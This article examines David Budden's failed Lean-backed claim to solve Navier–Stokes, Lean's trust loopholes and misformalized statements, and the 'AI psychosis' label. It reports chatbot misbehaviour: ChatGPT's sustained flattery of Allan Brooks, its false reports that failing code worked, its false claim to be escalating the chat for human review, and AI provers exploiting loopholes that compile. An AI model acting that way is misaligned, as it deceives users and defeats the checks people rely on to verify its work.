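# The "AI psychosis" framing of David Budden's Navier–Stokes claim

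## The Navier–Stokes problem, proof checking in Lean and the term "AI psychosis"

David Budden is a former engineering director at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In December 2025 he said that he was about to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of chatbots. He bet money on it and posted files for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the files did not solve the problem. By January 2026 commentators in several countries were calling this "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions or delusion-like beliefs that form or grow in conversations with a chatbot. The term is not a recognized diagnosis, and as far as anyone has reported, none of these commentators had examined him. Whether it fits depends partly on what he was trying to prove.

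### The four statements

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves. The unknowns are the fluid's velocity u and its pressure p, at every point in space and at every time t from zero onwards. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the official description of the problem, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives equations that in compact notation read:

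∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  div u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The right side has terms for friction (ν is the viscosity), pressure, and f, which is any external force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid does not compress.

The problem is whether a fluid that starts with a smooth velocity, meaning one that can be differentiated any number of times, keeps moving smoothly forever. It does for a short time, whatever the starting velocity. If the solution later stops being smooth, this is called blow-up, and Fefferman notes that the velocity would grow without limit as that moment approached. Mathematicians ruled out blow-up long ago for fluids in two dimensions, and in three dimensions for small enough starting velocities, but neither result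 helps much with the general case. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that "weak" solutions, which satisfy the equations only in an averaged sense, always exist, but nobody could show that they are smooth, or even that there is only one for each starting velocity. Fefferman thought that the standard methods looked inadequate and that the problem probably needed "some deep, new ideas".

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. It asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

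- A: In ordinary three-dimensional space with no external force, every smooth starting velocity that fades quickly at large distances leads to a solution that stays smooth, with bounded energy, for all time.
- B: The same holds, again with no external force, for a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space.
- C: In ordinary space there are a smooth starting velocity and a smooth external force for which no such solution exists.
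- D: The same breakdown can happen in the periodic setting, again with a smooth force allowed.

At least one of A and C must be true, and both could be. The opposite of A is a breakdown with the force set to zero, while C lets the prover choose any force that is smooth and fades at large distances and late times. Zero force is allowed, so a counterexample to A would prove C, but a proof of C that relies on a nonzero force would not settle A. B and D are related in the same way. Mathematicians distinguish the forced problem from the unforced one, which matters here because OpenAI's result of September 2026 concerns C and D, as MathWorld records.

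The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022) allow a resolution in either direction, but only a complete solution of the problem as officially described is eligible. The institute alone decides what counts as complete, so passing a proof checker doesn't by itself make a solution eligible.

### What it means for a Lean file to compile

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and their proofs. The user states a theorem and then gives a proof, usually through short commands that generate the detailed argument. A comparatively small core program, the kernel, checks that this argument proves the theorem. If nothing fails, the file compiles. AI provers depend on repeating this check and using the errors to revise the proof. *Goedel-Architect* (2026), which describes one such system, includes instructions for the model to compile early,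 read the errors, patch the proof and compile again. An argument that reads well but lacks substance will normally fail to compile.

Still, "it compiles" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because Lean has perfectly legitimate commands for taking things on trust.

The most common is the word "sorry", a placeholder for a proof that the author hasn't written yet. People often use it to outline a long argument before filling in the parts. A file that contains "sorry" still compiles, with a warning. According to the Lean Language Reference, "sorry" uses a special axiom that can prove anything, which is why it has no place in a finished proof. If the hard step of an argument ends in "sorry", the file contains no evidence for that step.

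An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but a user can add more. Lean checks only that an added axiom is well formed, so the user must make sure it is true. A user could declare as an axiom that fluids never blow up and derive statement A from it in one line, and the file would compile without errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine any proof built on them.

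The command native_decide is a subtler case. Some statements come down to a calculation, for instance checking a large but finite number of cases. Normally the kernel does the calculation itself, which can be slow. With native_decide, Lean turns the calculation into ordinary machine code, runs it and believes the answer. The proof then depends on the whole compiler being right as well as the kernel. Lean records the extra trust as an axiom of its own, visible in an example that Hanson (2026), in *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, posted to the Lean community's chat forum. On the same forum Srinivas (2025) pointed out that lean4checker, a separate program for re-checking Lean proofs, does not accept native_decide. (The kernel isn't beyond suspicion either. In a discussion between Carneiro, Rute and Voss (2025), Carneiro mentioned two bugs that had crept in with its shortcuts for fast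 arithmetic.)

The command #print axioms lists every axiom behind a theorem, including "sorry". How much more checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, from one meant to mislead. AI-written proofs don't fit neatly into either category, because a system that searches for anything that compiles may well find a loophole before it finds a proof, even if nobody intends to deceive. *Goedel-Architect* treats an added axiom or a native_decide as a violation, evidently to guard against this.

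Another error, which a list of axioms won't reveal, is to prove the wrong statement. The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement in the file, not the English sentence the author had in mind. If the two differ, the formal statement is a misformalization.

This could easily happen with the Navier–Stokes problem. Suppose someone writes statement A in Lean and forgets to require that the solution begin with the given starting velocity. A fluid that never moves satisfies the remaining conditions, so the "proof" takes a few lines. Or suppose the theorem has an extra hypothesis, hidden in a definition, that the velocity stays bounded. Blow-up requires an unbounded velocity, so the hypothesis assumes the hard part of the proof. Both files could compile with no "sorry" and no added axiom, but neither would prove anything about the prize problem.

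The usual defence is to have someone else write the theorem statement. Rute (2025) argued on the forum that a checker should compare the theorem in a submitted proof with a reference version written by another party. *Goedel-Architect* takes this approach, keeping only the body of the submitted proof and rebuilding it under the original statement. Where no agreed reference exists, a person who knows the field has to read the definitions one by one. The formal theorem must have the same hypotheses and the same conclusion as the informal one, which is the standard *AIProver* (2026) gives for translating research mathematics into Lean. This standard is harder to meet than to state. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) catalogues defects in the Lean problem sets that researchers use to test AI provers, including formal statements that assert an answer contradicting the written solution.

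### From a psychiatrist's guess to a headline

The idea behind "AI psychosis" predates the press coverage. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might bring on delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He argued that it is unsettling to talk to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine, and that it is worse when the machine confirms far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases yet, so he wrote hypothetical ones. In one, as PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* recounts, a person was convinced they had devised a planet-saving climate plan with ChatGPT.

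Østergaard's worry about confirmation concerns what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers tune chatbots on users' ratings, and users like praise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release because it was too fawning. Over the following months, newspapers and magazines began to report on people who came out of long chatbot conversations with strange and sometimes dangerous beliefs, and the terms "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" spread with the reports. Østergaard returned to the subject that August in an editorial subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody had tested it.

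### Allan Brooks

One of those reports, which became a rough template for later readers, was about Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto. He had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. In May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over the next three weeks. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times later went through the transcript, which included more than a million words from ChatGPT. DT Next syndicated their article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

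The trouble began when Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". They developed a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT proposed using it to break the encryption that protects banks and governments. It wrote real programs to do this and reported success even when they failed. Brooks then felt obliged to warn the authorities, including the US National Security Agency, but hardly anyone answered. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time.

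Hill and Freedman showed some of the material to the mathematician Terence Tao, who noticed that it blurred the precise technical meanings of terms with their everyday ones. He also said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often take the easiest path and "just cheat". Brooks couldn't spot these problems because he had no training in mathematics or programming. His lack of training is a large part of the article's explanation of what happened to him, and the part that is hardest to apply to a professional engineer.

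Brooks began to doubt his discovery when another chatbot, Google's Gemini, put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Hill and Freedman attribute this answer to Gemini's having received the whole story in a single message, with no earlier conversation. To test this, they gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation, and both continued much as ChatGPT had. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, a long article in the magazine Toronto Life, adds that Brooks had already consulted Gemini once, with leading questions, and it had replied that if the theory were viable, his would be a mind almost without precedent. This earlier attempt is an example of confirmatory prompting, which means asking a chatbot to check work in a way that invites approval instead of a search for errors. Gemini gave the discouraging answer only when he asked neutrally for the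 odds that such a framework was wrong. He then spent half an hour passing messages between Gemini and ChatGPT, which convinced him that the theory was wrong.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the full transcript. Nolan (2025) writes in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that ChatGPT had repeatedly assured Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools over a stretch of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the tools found unwavering agreement in 86 per cent of them and flattery of Brooks as unique in 91 per cent. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

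Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She cited his lost sleep, missed meals and grandiosity, and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither opinion settles whether he was psychotic, because Vasan was working from a transcript and the therapist met him after he had lost the belief.

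### What clinicians mean, and where they disagree

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the American diagnostic manual's definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychiatrists also exempt beliefs shared by a person's culture, such as religious convictions that seem odd to outsiders. An overvalued idea is a belief held more strongly than the evidence warrants, but less fixed than a delusion. Psychosis is a broader term that can also include hallucinations and disorganised speech.

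The manual's definition requires a delusion to be "fixed", so being wrong, even about something enormous, isn't enough. Brooks dismissed his brother's warning that he was manic, which looks like a sign of a fixed belief, but he also kept asking for disproof and gave up the theory once he got it. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the proposed mechanisms, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that confirmation bias, overvalued ideas or the pull of a closed group may be better comparisons when previously healthy people develop such beliefs. They prefer the narrower term "AI-associated delusions" and stress that no reported case has established that a chatbot was the cause.

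Others keep the popular phrase but limit what it implies. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it only as a descriptive label and do not propose a new syndrome. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, likewise states that it is not an established diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, are more comfortable with the term and outline a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a model's sycophancy and errors.

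The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* that if social media lead a thousand people to the same crazy belief, the cultural exemption applies and none of them is psychotic, but the exemption fails if chatbots lead each of them to a different crazy belief. He wonders whether that is a real difference or just a convention. He also insists on a category that psychiatry mostly leaves alone, the crackpot. His example is a relative, happily married and retired from a successful business, who has a private theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. Chatbots seem to have revived the man's interest in the theory but didn't give it to him, and Alexander does not consider him ill.

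### How common it is

Alexander also made what seems to be the first estimate of how common AI psychosis is in the general population. He asked his readers, without telling them the subject beforehand, whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of it, and 4,156 people replied. He assumed that each would know of any cases among about 150 people (family, co-workers and their hundred closest friends), or 623,400 in all. They reported 77 cases, or roughly one in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

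The 150 is a guess, and friends are not diagnosticians. Alexander tested the method on two facts he could look up, the frequency of identical twins and of men called Michael, and both estimates were close. But people are more likely to know a friend's name than a friend's private theory of physics, so the true figure could be higher.

Of the 60 descriptions that were clear enough to classify and seemed relevant, 19 were of people who had a psychotic illness before they used a chatbot, and another 19 were of people with some other obvious risk factor. Sixteen were of people with no known risk factor who had merely become "somewhat crackpottish", for instance about mathematics. The remaining six were of people who had gone from apparent health to what sounded like full psychosis. Counting only those six lowers his estimate to about one in 100,000 a year.

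OpenAI's far larger figure measures something different, because it includes people who would have been unwell without ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) put the share of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 per cent, or more than half a million of its 800 million users. OpenAI warns that detecting anything so rare means tolerating false positives. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not describing in detail how it identified the conversations.

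The strongest clinical evidence comes from hospital records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28, or 0.013 per cent, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and seemed to have set off new symptoms in three who were previously healthy. More than half of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, which suggests to the researchers that people are more vulnerable early in an illness.

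Those 28 cases are probably an undercount, since a case appears only if the clinician or patient mentioned chatbots and someone wrote it down. The study also included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so it could not have captured someone who became unreasonably sure of a mathematical discovery but stayed otherwise well and never saw a psychiatrist. Of these counts, only Alexander's lists such people separately, with 16 of them compared with six previously healthy people who became psychotic.

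## The bet and the posted proof files, December 2025 to January 2026

By December 2025 David Budden had left DeepMind and was running a start-up called Pingyou. His old job gave his claim some early credibility, because DeepMind was working on Navier–Stokes. In June Nguyễn (2025), in *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, had pointed the Lean community's chat forum to a newspaper report that the company was pursuing the prize with the Spanish mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano. In September the company's researchers published a paper, which Budden did not co-author, on blow-ups they had found in related fluid equations using small neural networks.

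Most of the detail about his files comes from another thread on that forum, Freeman (2026), *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. Tim Freeman, a newcomer, opened it on 2 January after repeatedly getting false answers from Google's Gemini that such a discussion already existed. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and one of Lean's best-known advocates, wrote there that the DeepMind connection had given Budden some credibility at the very beginning, but "it all fell apart within a few hours".

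### The bet

The stake was $10,000. To win, Budden had to upload a paper by the end of 2025 to arXiv, where mathematicians post their work before publication, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had to recognise the paper as a solution. Marcus Hutter, a well-known AI theorist, and Isaac King took the other side, according to *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a prediction market on the website Manifold. Neither condition required a Lean proof. Budden used Lean to back up his claim, which was much faster than waiting for the institute.

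Timothy Chow, a participant in the forum thread, noted that arXiv moderators can hold a paper for weeks or reject it, and that the bet's terms didn't specify whether a rejected upload would count. Mirek Olšák, another participant, thought submitting the paper would be enough. Chow replied that the bet's wording was "upload", and that a paper which never appears on the site has arguably not been uploaded. Buzzard cut this argument short on 3 January because there was no paper to argue about. Chow also suggested a second bet of a million dollars, with a neutral party holding the money and Lean used to check the mathematics, partly to fund better standards of proof checking.

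It is hard to tell which of the four prize statements Budden said he had proved. The bet refers only to a paper that "provides a solution to the Navier-Stokes Smoothness and Existence problem", which names the problem but doesn't specify whether the fluid stays smooth or blows up. Freeman described the claim as a Lean proof that the equation is "well behaved", which would mean A or B, the two statements in which the fluid stays smooth. But Freeman was a newcomer paraphrasing a claim he was still trying to find out about. If he was right, Budden was claiming the opposite of what the DeepMind team was looking for, since their method searches for blow-ups.

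### The first files

According to Learning Library's *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*, the transcript of a talk about AI in the workplace, Budden posted equations produced with ChatGPT 5.2 and what he called a Lean proof over the weekend of 20 December. The Lean code did not compile, and for Buzzard that meant the affair "was all over on day 1". Olšák found so many errors in the first file that he suspected nobody had tried to run it. He thought it looked like the result of asking ChatGPT or Gemini to translate a mathematical document into Lean. Because of the errors, readers had to judge the argument by how convincing it looked.

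Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, summed up the code on 3 January. He counted at least one screenshot, two files that Budden posted on separate occasions, and one that Budden shared privately with the mathematician Elliot Glazer. Rute wrote that the early files were "very circular in their logic", with many axioms and assumptions. So even if someone had fixed the errors and the early code had compiled, it would have assumed the difficult part of the problem instead of proving it.

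One early file was named ns-lite.lean. It may well be the one Buzzard and Olšák described, since Rute counted only two public files. Glazer remarked on the Manifold page that everyone agreed the file was invalid but that, as far as he could tell, nobody had checked whether it even stated the right problem. Another commenter then checked and found that it pretty clearly didn't. The file represented various physical quantities as functions from the real numbers to the real numbers, which take in one number and return one number.

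A fluid's velocity can't be a function from single numbers to single numbers, because it depends on three coordinates of position and one of time, and its value is a vector with three components. Mathematicians in this field do use such functions, for example to track a fluid's total energy over time, but they first have to define the flow. A theorem about such functions alone doesn't establish whether a three-dimensional fluid stays smooth.

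### A misuse of native_decide

Olšák also objected to a line, reportedly from the early code, that gives the command native_decide as the entire proof that e⁻² is less than 0.14. The inequality is true, since e⁻² is about 0.135, but this command can't prove it.

A calculation can settle a question such as whether 97 is prime, so native_decide suits it. But mathlib, the community's large library of formal mathematics, defines each real number through an endless sequence of increasingly accurate fractions, rather than as a rounded decimal. No program can always decide which of two such numbers is smaller, because they might agree to as many digits as it has time to compute. Lean therefore has nothing to run, and it rejects the line.

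In the same thread, Snir Broshi posted a three-line proof that does work. It rewrites e⁻² as the square of e⁻¹, applies a bound for e⁻¹ that mathlib already contains (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368), and uses a standard command for the remaining arithmetic.

Rute thought people had overreacted to native_decide, since it has practical uses, sometimes as a first step, and the code didn't compile at that point anyway. Glazer answered that anyone claiming to have settled a very famous conjecture in Lean has to meet the highest standard, and called the command "a yellow flag rather than a red flag". Rute seems right about the command in general, but this use is more telling because the step is routine and Lean would have rejected it the first time anyone ran the file.

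### The prompts

Budden also shared some of his prompts. The speaker in the Learning Library talk repeats others' observation that Budden asked the chatbot to check his work in a way that invited confirmation rather than criticism. The speaker says that he is not a mathematician and was relying on people who knew more. The talk gives no examples of the prompts, although a good deal depends on their wording, as it did when Allan Brooks consulted Gemini.

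It is also unclear how much of the work was Budden's and how much was ChatGPT's. He might have had his own idea and used the model to write it up, or the idea might have come from the model. Olšák's guess about the first file would fit either case.

### The odds on 24 December

By 21 December users of Manifold, where people bet with play money, were trading on how the Lean proof would turn out. The market's creator, who uses the name Simon74fe, offered six outcomes. On 24 December the odds were:

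| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No proof, or code that doesn't compile | 35% |
| Incomplete proof, for instance one that uses "sorry" or an added axiom | 31% |
| Wrong problem or misformalization | 24% |
| Mathematical error or other issue | 6% |
| A bug in Lean itself | 3% |
| Validated as correct | 2% |

The traders thus considered a valid proof slightly less likely than a bug in Lean, although a difference of one percentage point means little in a small market. The more interesting disagreement was over how Budden would fail, with 90 per cent of the probability split fairly evenly among three outcomes.

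Those three outcomes overlap, and the commenters discussed how to classify a file with more than one defect. Simon74fe first wanted a wrong problem statement to take precedence over an incomplete proof, because someone who states the wrong problem hasn't attempted the real one. Glazer pointed out, using the ns-lite file as an example, that hardly anyone will read the problem statement closely once an automatic check has found an added axiom. Simon74fe accepted this and ruled that such a file would count as an incomplete proof if nobody had verified the statement.

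### The file that compiled

Glazer coached Budden, and Rute thought that Budden had learned to use Lean correctly as a result. Budden later posted a file that compiled. Rute said it was the only one that did, and that it was "not a complete proof of NS by any means". According to Olšák, Budden himself presented its contents as basic results, though Olšák didn't know enough about the subject to say how hard they were.

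Rute also thought that the file measured size with the sup norm where Budden meant the L² norm. For a vector with components 3, 4 and 0, the L² norm is the ordinary length, 5, while the sup norm is the largest component, 4. Beginners in Lean easily make this mistake, because Lean gives a plain list of coordinates the sup norm unless the user asks for Euclidean space. If this is what Rute had in mind, the slip is minor, since the two norms of a three-component vector never differ by more than a factor of √3.

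It would be far more serious if the norm applied to the whole flow. The L² norm would then correspond to the fluid's total energy, and with no outside force, friction can only reduce that energy. The sup norm would be the fluid's greatest speed anywhere, and proving that it stays bounded would essentially solve the problem. Rute mentioned the point only in passing and did not say which he meant.

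Budden then shared a screenshot of the many errors he was still trying to fix. No one on the forum had heard from him since when Rute wrote his summary on 3 January. Rute concluded that Budden had "never had anything remotely resembling a working Lean proof". He based this partly on the simplicity of the code and partly on Budden's remarks about writing all of it at the last minute, which suggested that he had not already had a finished proof.

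### The flaw in the LeanDojo statement

On 2 January Tomas Skrivan, another participant in the thread, noticed that Budden said he was using a ready-made Lean statement of the problem from LeanDojo, an open-source project on AI and theorem proving. Skrivan remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and full of problems. Within a few hours, he and Olšák had shown that the statement was useless.

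In words, the LeanDojo statement was that either every valid set of starting conditions has a smooth solution for all time, or some set of starting conditions leads to a breakdown. Each half had its own error.

The half about existence required a solution whose lifetime T equals infinity, but T was declared as a real number, which can't be infinite. Lean accepted this because it can convert a real number into a larger system that includes infinity. But the converted number is still finite, so the equation T = ∞ is always false. No solution could meet the condition, not even that of a fluid that never moves. Olšák proved this in a few lines, and Eric Wieser, a regular contributor to mathlib, found a one-word proof.

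The half about breakdown said, in effect, that some smooth solution lasts until a time T and that none lasts longer. Every solution in the file also had a domain, the set of points at which it must satisfy the equations. To refute the claim of a breakdown:

1. Take the solution that supposedly lasts longest.
2. Replace its domain with the empty set.
3. Change its lifetime from T to T + 1.

Because there are now no points at which any condition has to hold, the new "solution" automatically satisfies the equation of motion, incompressibility and both smoothness conditions. It also outlasts the supposedly longest-lasting solution, and breakdown is impossible.

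Olšák jokingly posted the result as his own "full end-to-end Lean solution" of the problem and invited people to invest in his AI company, if he had one. Since both halves of the statement are false, the whole statement is false too (a fluid at rest shows that valid starting conditions exist). Nobody, including Budden, could have proved this version of the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean without a false axiom or a bug, even if they had solved the actual problem.

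Lean experts had warned about errors of this kind nine months earlier. Joseph (2025) announced the collection in March in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, where he wrote that he was not a mathematician and asked for corrections. Kim Morrison told him that a default value in Lean is only a suggestion, which the user can override with anything. She was talking about a different part of the file, but the domain had the same defect. Someone had evidently mistaken its sensible default for a requirement.

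Mario Carneiro raised another objection in the same discussion. If one half of an either/or statement is the negation of the other, the whole statement is true by elementary logic, and proving it doesn't show which half is true. Johan Commelin added that a genuine solution would have to begin by choosing a half. So the LeanDojo statement, which was false as written, would have been trivially true if it had been written as intended.

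Blaming Budden for the flaw would be unfair. Rute named Glazer as one of those who had urged people to use this version. Glazer replied that he had said on Twitter that it needed more scrutiny, and he called it "quite irresponsible" of the LeanDojo team to have rated one of its own Navier–Stokes statements 5 out of 5 for completeness. The flaw also doesn't explain why Budden failed. Skrivan worried that an AI system would find the loophole and bury it in the middle of a long, impressive-looking proof. Rute saw no sign of that, because none of Budden's code was anywhere near complete.

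Olšák reported the problem to LeanDojo on 3 January. The project's own record in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* shows that the repairs took most of the year. The team closed the empty-domain loophole in April 2026. It removed the either/or in June, restored it in July and removed it again in September. The four prize statements are now separate targets, and a test file proves, without any fluid dynamics, that at least one of them must hold. The only extra step is rescaling speed and time to turn a breakdown at one viscosity into a breakdown at any other.

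### A corrected statement

Rute also wanted a correct version somewhere more official, and suggested mathlib or Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Skrivan posted a draft that afternoon. He first wrote two theorems, one for existence and one for breakdown, and expected them to be opposites. He then noticed that they weren't, because only the breakdown theorem allows an external force. After consulting the institute's official wording, he wrote all four statements and submitted them to the DeepMind collection by the evening of 3 January.

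The draft in the thread also had a gap, because it did not require the starting velocity to satisfy div u = 0, the condition that the fluid doesn't compress. A smooth solution must satisfy this equation at every later moment and therefore, by continuity, at the start. A starting velocity that violates it has no smooth solution, so anyone could "prove" breakdown just by choosing one. The version now in Formal Conjectures, which follows Fefferman statement by statement, includes the missing condition.

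Skrivan had also been unsure whether the equations should hold from time zero or only after it. The ordinary derivative is undefined at time zero because there is no earlier moment to compare with. Formal Conjectures imposes the equations from time zero, using a one-sided derivative, while LeanDojo imposes them only afterwards. For a smooth flow, either choice works. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to Formal Conjectures, admitted to having approved wrong statements there the week before, so Budden was not the only person to find this part difficult.

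### After the deadline

No paper had appeared on arXiv by the end of the year. On 5 January Wieser quoted a post in which Budden swore at Lean and said he still meant to finish. "I'm fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs", Budden wrote. This is the closest he came to describing what the chatbots contributed.

Some of the complaint was reasonable. His code ran into trouble because the version of Lean on his computer was incompatible with the one in the web editor, which Glazer had encouraged him to use so that others could check his work. Mathlib changes constantly, and Wieser traced some of the errors to a reorganisation of the part that handles norms, which had taken effect more than a release earlier. Olšák agreed that Lean is much less convenient for differential equations than ordinary algebra software, but said he would expect a system clever enough to solve a Millennium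 problem to cope with this somehow. Rute thought it would have helped a lot if Budden had posted complete projects, which specify the versions they need, instead of single files.

Incompatible software versions can stop a finished proof from running on another machine, but resolving the incompatibility would not complete an unfinished proof.

Under the terms of the bet, Budden lost, unless he uploaded something before the new year that the moderators never released. It is unclear how he, Hutter and King settled it. The Manifold market gave him until the end of January to produce a complete Lean proof, and its rules excluded teasers, partial snippets and code that fails to compile. If he posted nothing more substantial in those last weeks, the outcome that fits best is "no proof released", which was also the traders' favourite on 24 December.

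## How commentators came to call it AI psychosis

While traders on Manifold were still betting on how Budden's proof would fail, a business commentator attributed Budden's claim to "LLM-induced psychosis". In a video titled *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*, he called Budden the most prominent recent example of it. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and he uses the phrase much as others use "AI psychosis". He mentions the weekend of 20 December and refers to 2026 as next year, so he must have recorded the video in the last days of December, before the bet had run out.

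Learning Library's transcript of the video doesn't name the speaker, but he is almost certainly Nate B. Jones, who hosts the podcast AI News & Strategy Daily. His episode *If This Can Happen to an Ex-DeepMind Leader* (Jones, 2026) is about as long as the video and advertises the same points about Budden, confirmation bias and the testing of executives. The transcript is machine-made and has some obvious mistakes. It spells Budden's surname several ways and gives the deadline for his proof as 1 December, which was before he had posted the files. Other individual words may also be wrong, but Jones makes most of his main points more than once.

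### A warning for executives

Jones was talking to people who run companies or build things with AI. For them, a former DeepMind director was a more worrying example than Allan Brooks, whose story depended heavily on his lack of training in mathematics or programming. Jones says the problem can affect people who seem "very sober, very levelheaded", not only those "on the edges of society".

The idea that chatbots could cause breakdowns in successful tech insiders had been around since at least the summer of 2025. In July, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that people in the industry were speaking out after a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have had a breakdown brought on by ChatGPT. When Budden later posted his files, commentators could easily describe his case the same way.

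Jones also links Budden to much more serious cases. He opens with lawsuits in which families allege that AI led their relatives to commit violence, predicts that the problem will reach the workplace in 2026, and then introduces Budden as the leading example. His account of Budden includes no violence or threat to anyone, and only the word "psychosis" connects Budden's case to the lawsuits.

### "Everyone is convinced"

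Jones's main evidence is the opinion of other people. He says that mathematicians and others "much smarter than me" had looked at Budden's equations and Lean code, and that "everyone is convinced" Budden was suffering from LLM-induced psychosis. He doesn't name any of these people, quote Budden, or cite a clinician.

The only mathematician Jones names is Terence Tao, whom he cites on another subject. According to Jones, Tao isn't even convinced that the Navier–Stokes problem can be solved, because fluids may not follow "a single smooth equation". This seems to confuse whether fluids always stay smooth with whether the problem can be solved. A mathematician may well doubt that fluids always stay smooth, but the Clay Mathematics Institute would also accept a proof that they don't, so this doubt is no reason to think the problem unsolvable. The confusion makes Budden's claim sound more detached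 from reality than it was. The claim was extremely ambitious, but DeepMind researchers were working on the same problem.

Later in the talk, Jones describes the mathematicians' reaction quite differently. He says they thought the Lean proof looked "a little bit shaky", or "sketchy". These are well-founded opinions about the proof, but people can agree that a proof is worthless and still disagree about why its author posted it. Jones moves from agreement about the proof to agreement about the motive without giving any evidence for the latter.

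He might have been repeating what he had read on Twitter, where most of the early discussion took place. Eric Vergo, who posted in the Lean forum thread that Freeman started on 2 January, wrote that people on Twitter had quickly pointed out the flaws in the files. Vergo added that some of the surrounding talk was "not great" and that he preferred not to repeat it. Some people on Twitter may well have been calling Budden psychotic.

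### What the Lean users thought

Forum posts from a few days later show little sign that everyone was convinced in December. Mirek Olšák said "the common belief" was that Budden was nowhere near a solution and was making bold claims to draw attention to his start-up. Tomas Skrivan said Budden sounded "like any other crank" and asked who he was and why people took him more seriously than anyone else who lazily asks a chatbot to solve an open problem. Kevin Buzzard called the affair a farce. Jason Rute, going by the code and Budden's own remarks, thought Budden's public claims had been "ambitious promises to deliver".

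None of them mentioned psychosis. Matthew Coke came closest when he said that anyone who takes on a problem this large can get lost, misjudge the timing or "fall for delusions". His point was general and fairly sympathetic, since he thought there was something to learn from the attempt.

Olšák and Jones were both summarizing other people's opinions, and their summaries are hard to reconcile. Someone can make a bold claim for publicity without believing it, but the psychosis explanation requires that Budden sincerely thought he was close. Olšák gives no evidence about Budden's motives, Jones gives none about his mental health, and neither indicates how many people he had in mind. The word "crank" is rude, but it implies neither dishonesty nor illness, and it is close to the category of crackpot that Scott Alexander wanted to keep separate from psychosis.

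The thread also suggests why later commentators may have had trouble finding a mathematician to quote. Buzzard wrote on 2 January that, to his dismay, a journalist had contacted him about Budden that day. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician, was refusing to discuss the matter on Twitter and ignoring journalists' requests, hoping it would go away, though he wondered aloud whether this was a mistake. As a compromise, Artie Khovanov suggested briefing journalists bluntly but off the record, so that the press would hear some expert pushback against dubious viral claims without anyone having to break academic norms. The suggestion was sensible, but it would still have left journalists without a named expert.

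### Jones's symptoms

Jones calls the confirmatory style of the prompts that Budden shared "a classic symptom of LLM psychosis". He sees another symptom in rejecting the judgement of one's peers, the attitude that "me and AI are right" and everyone else is wrong.

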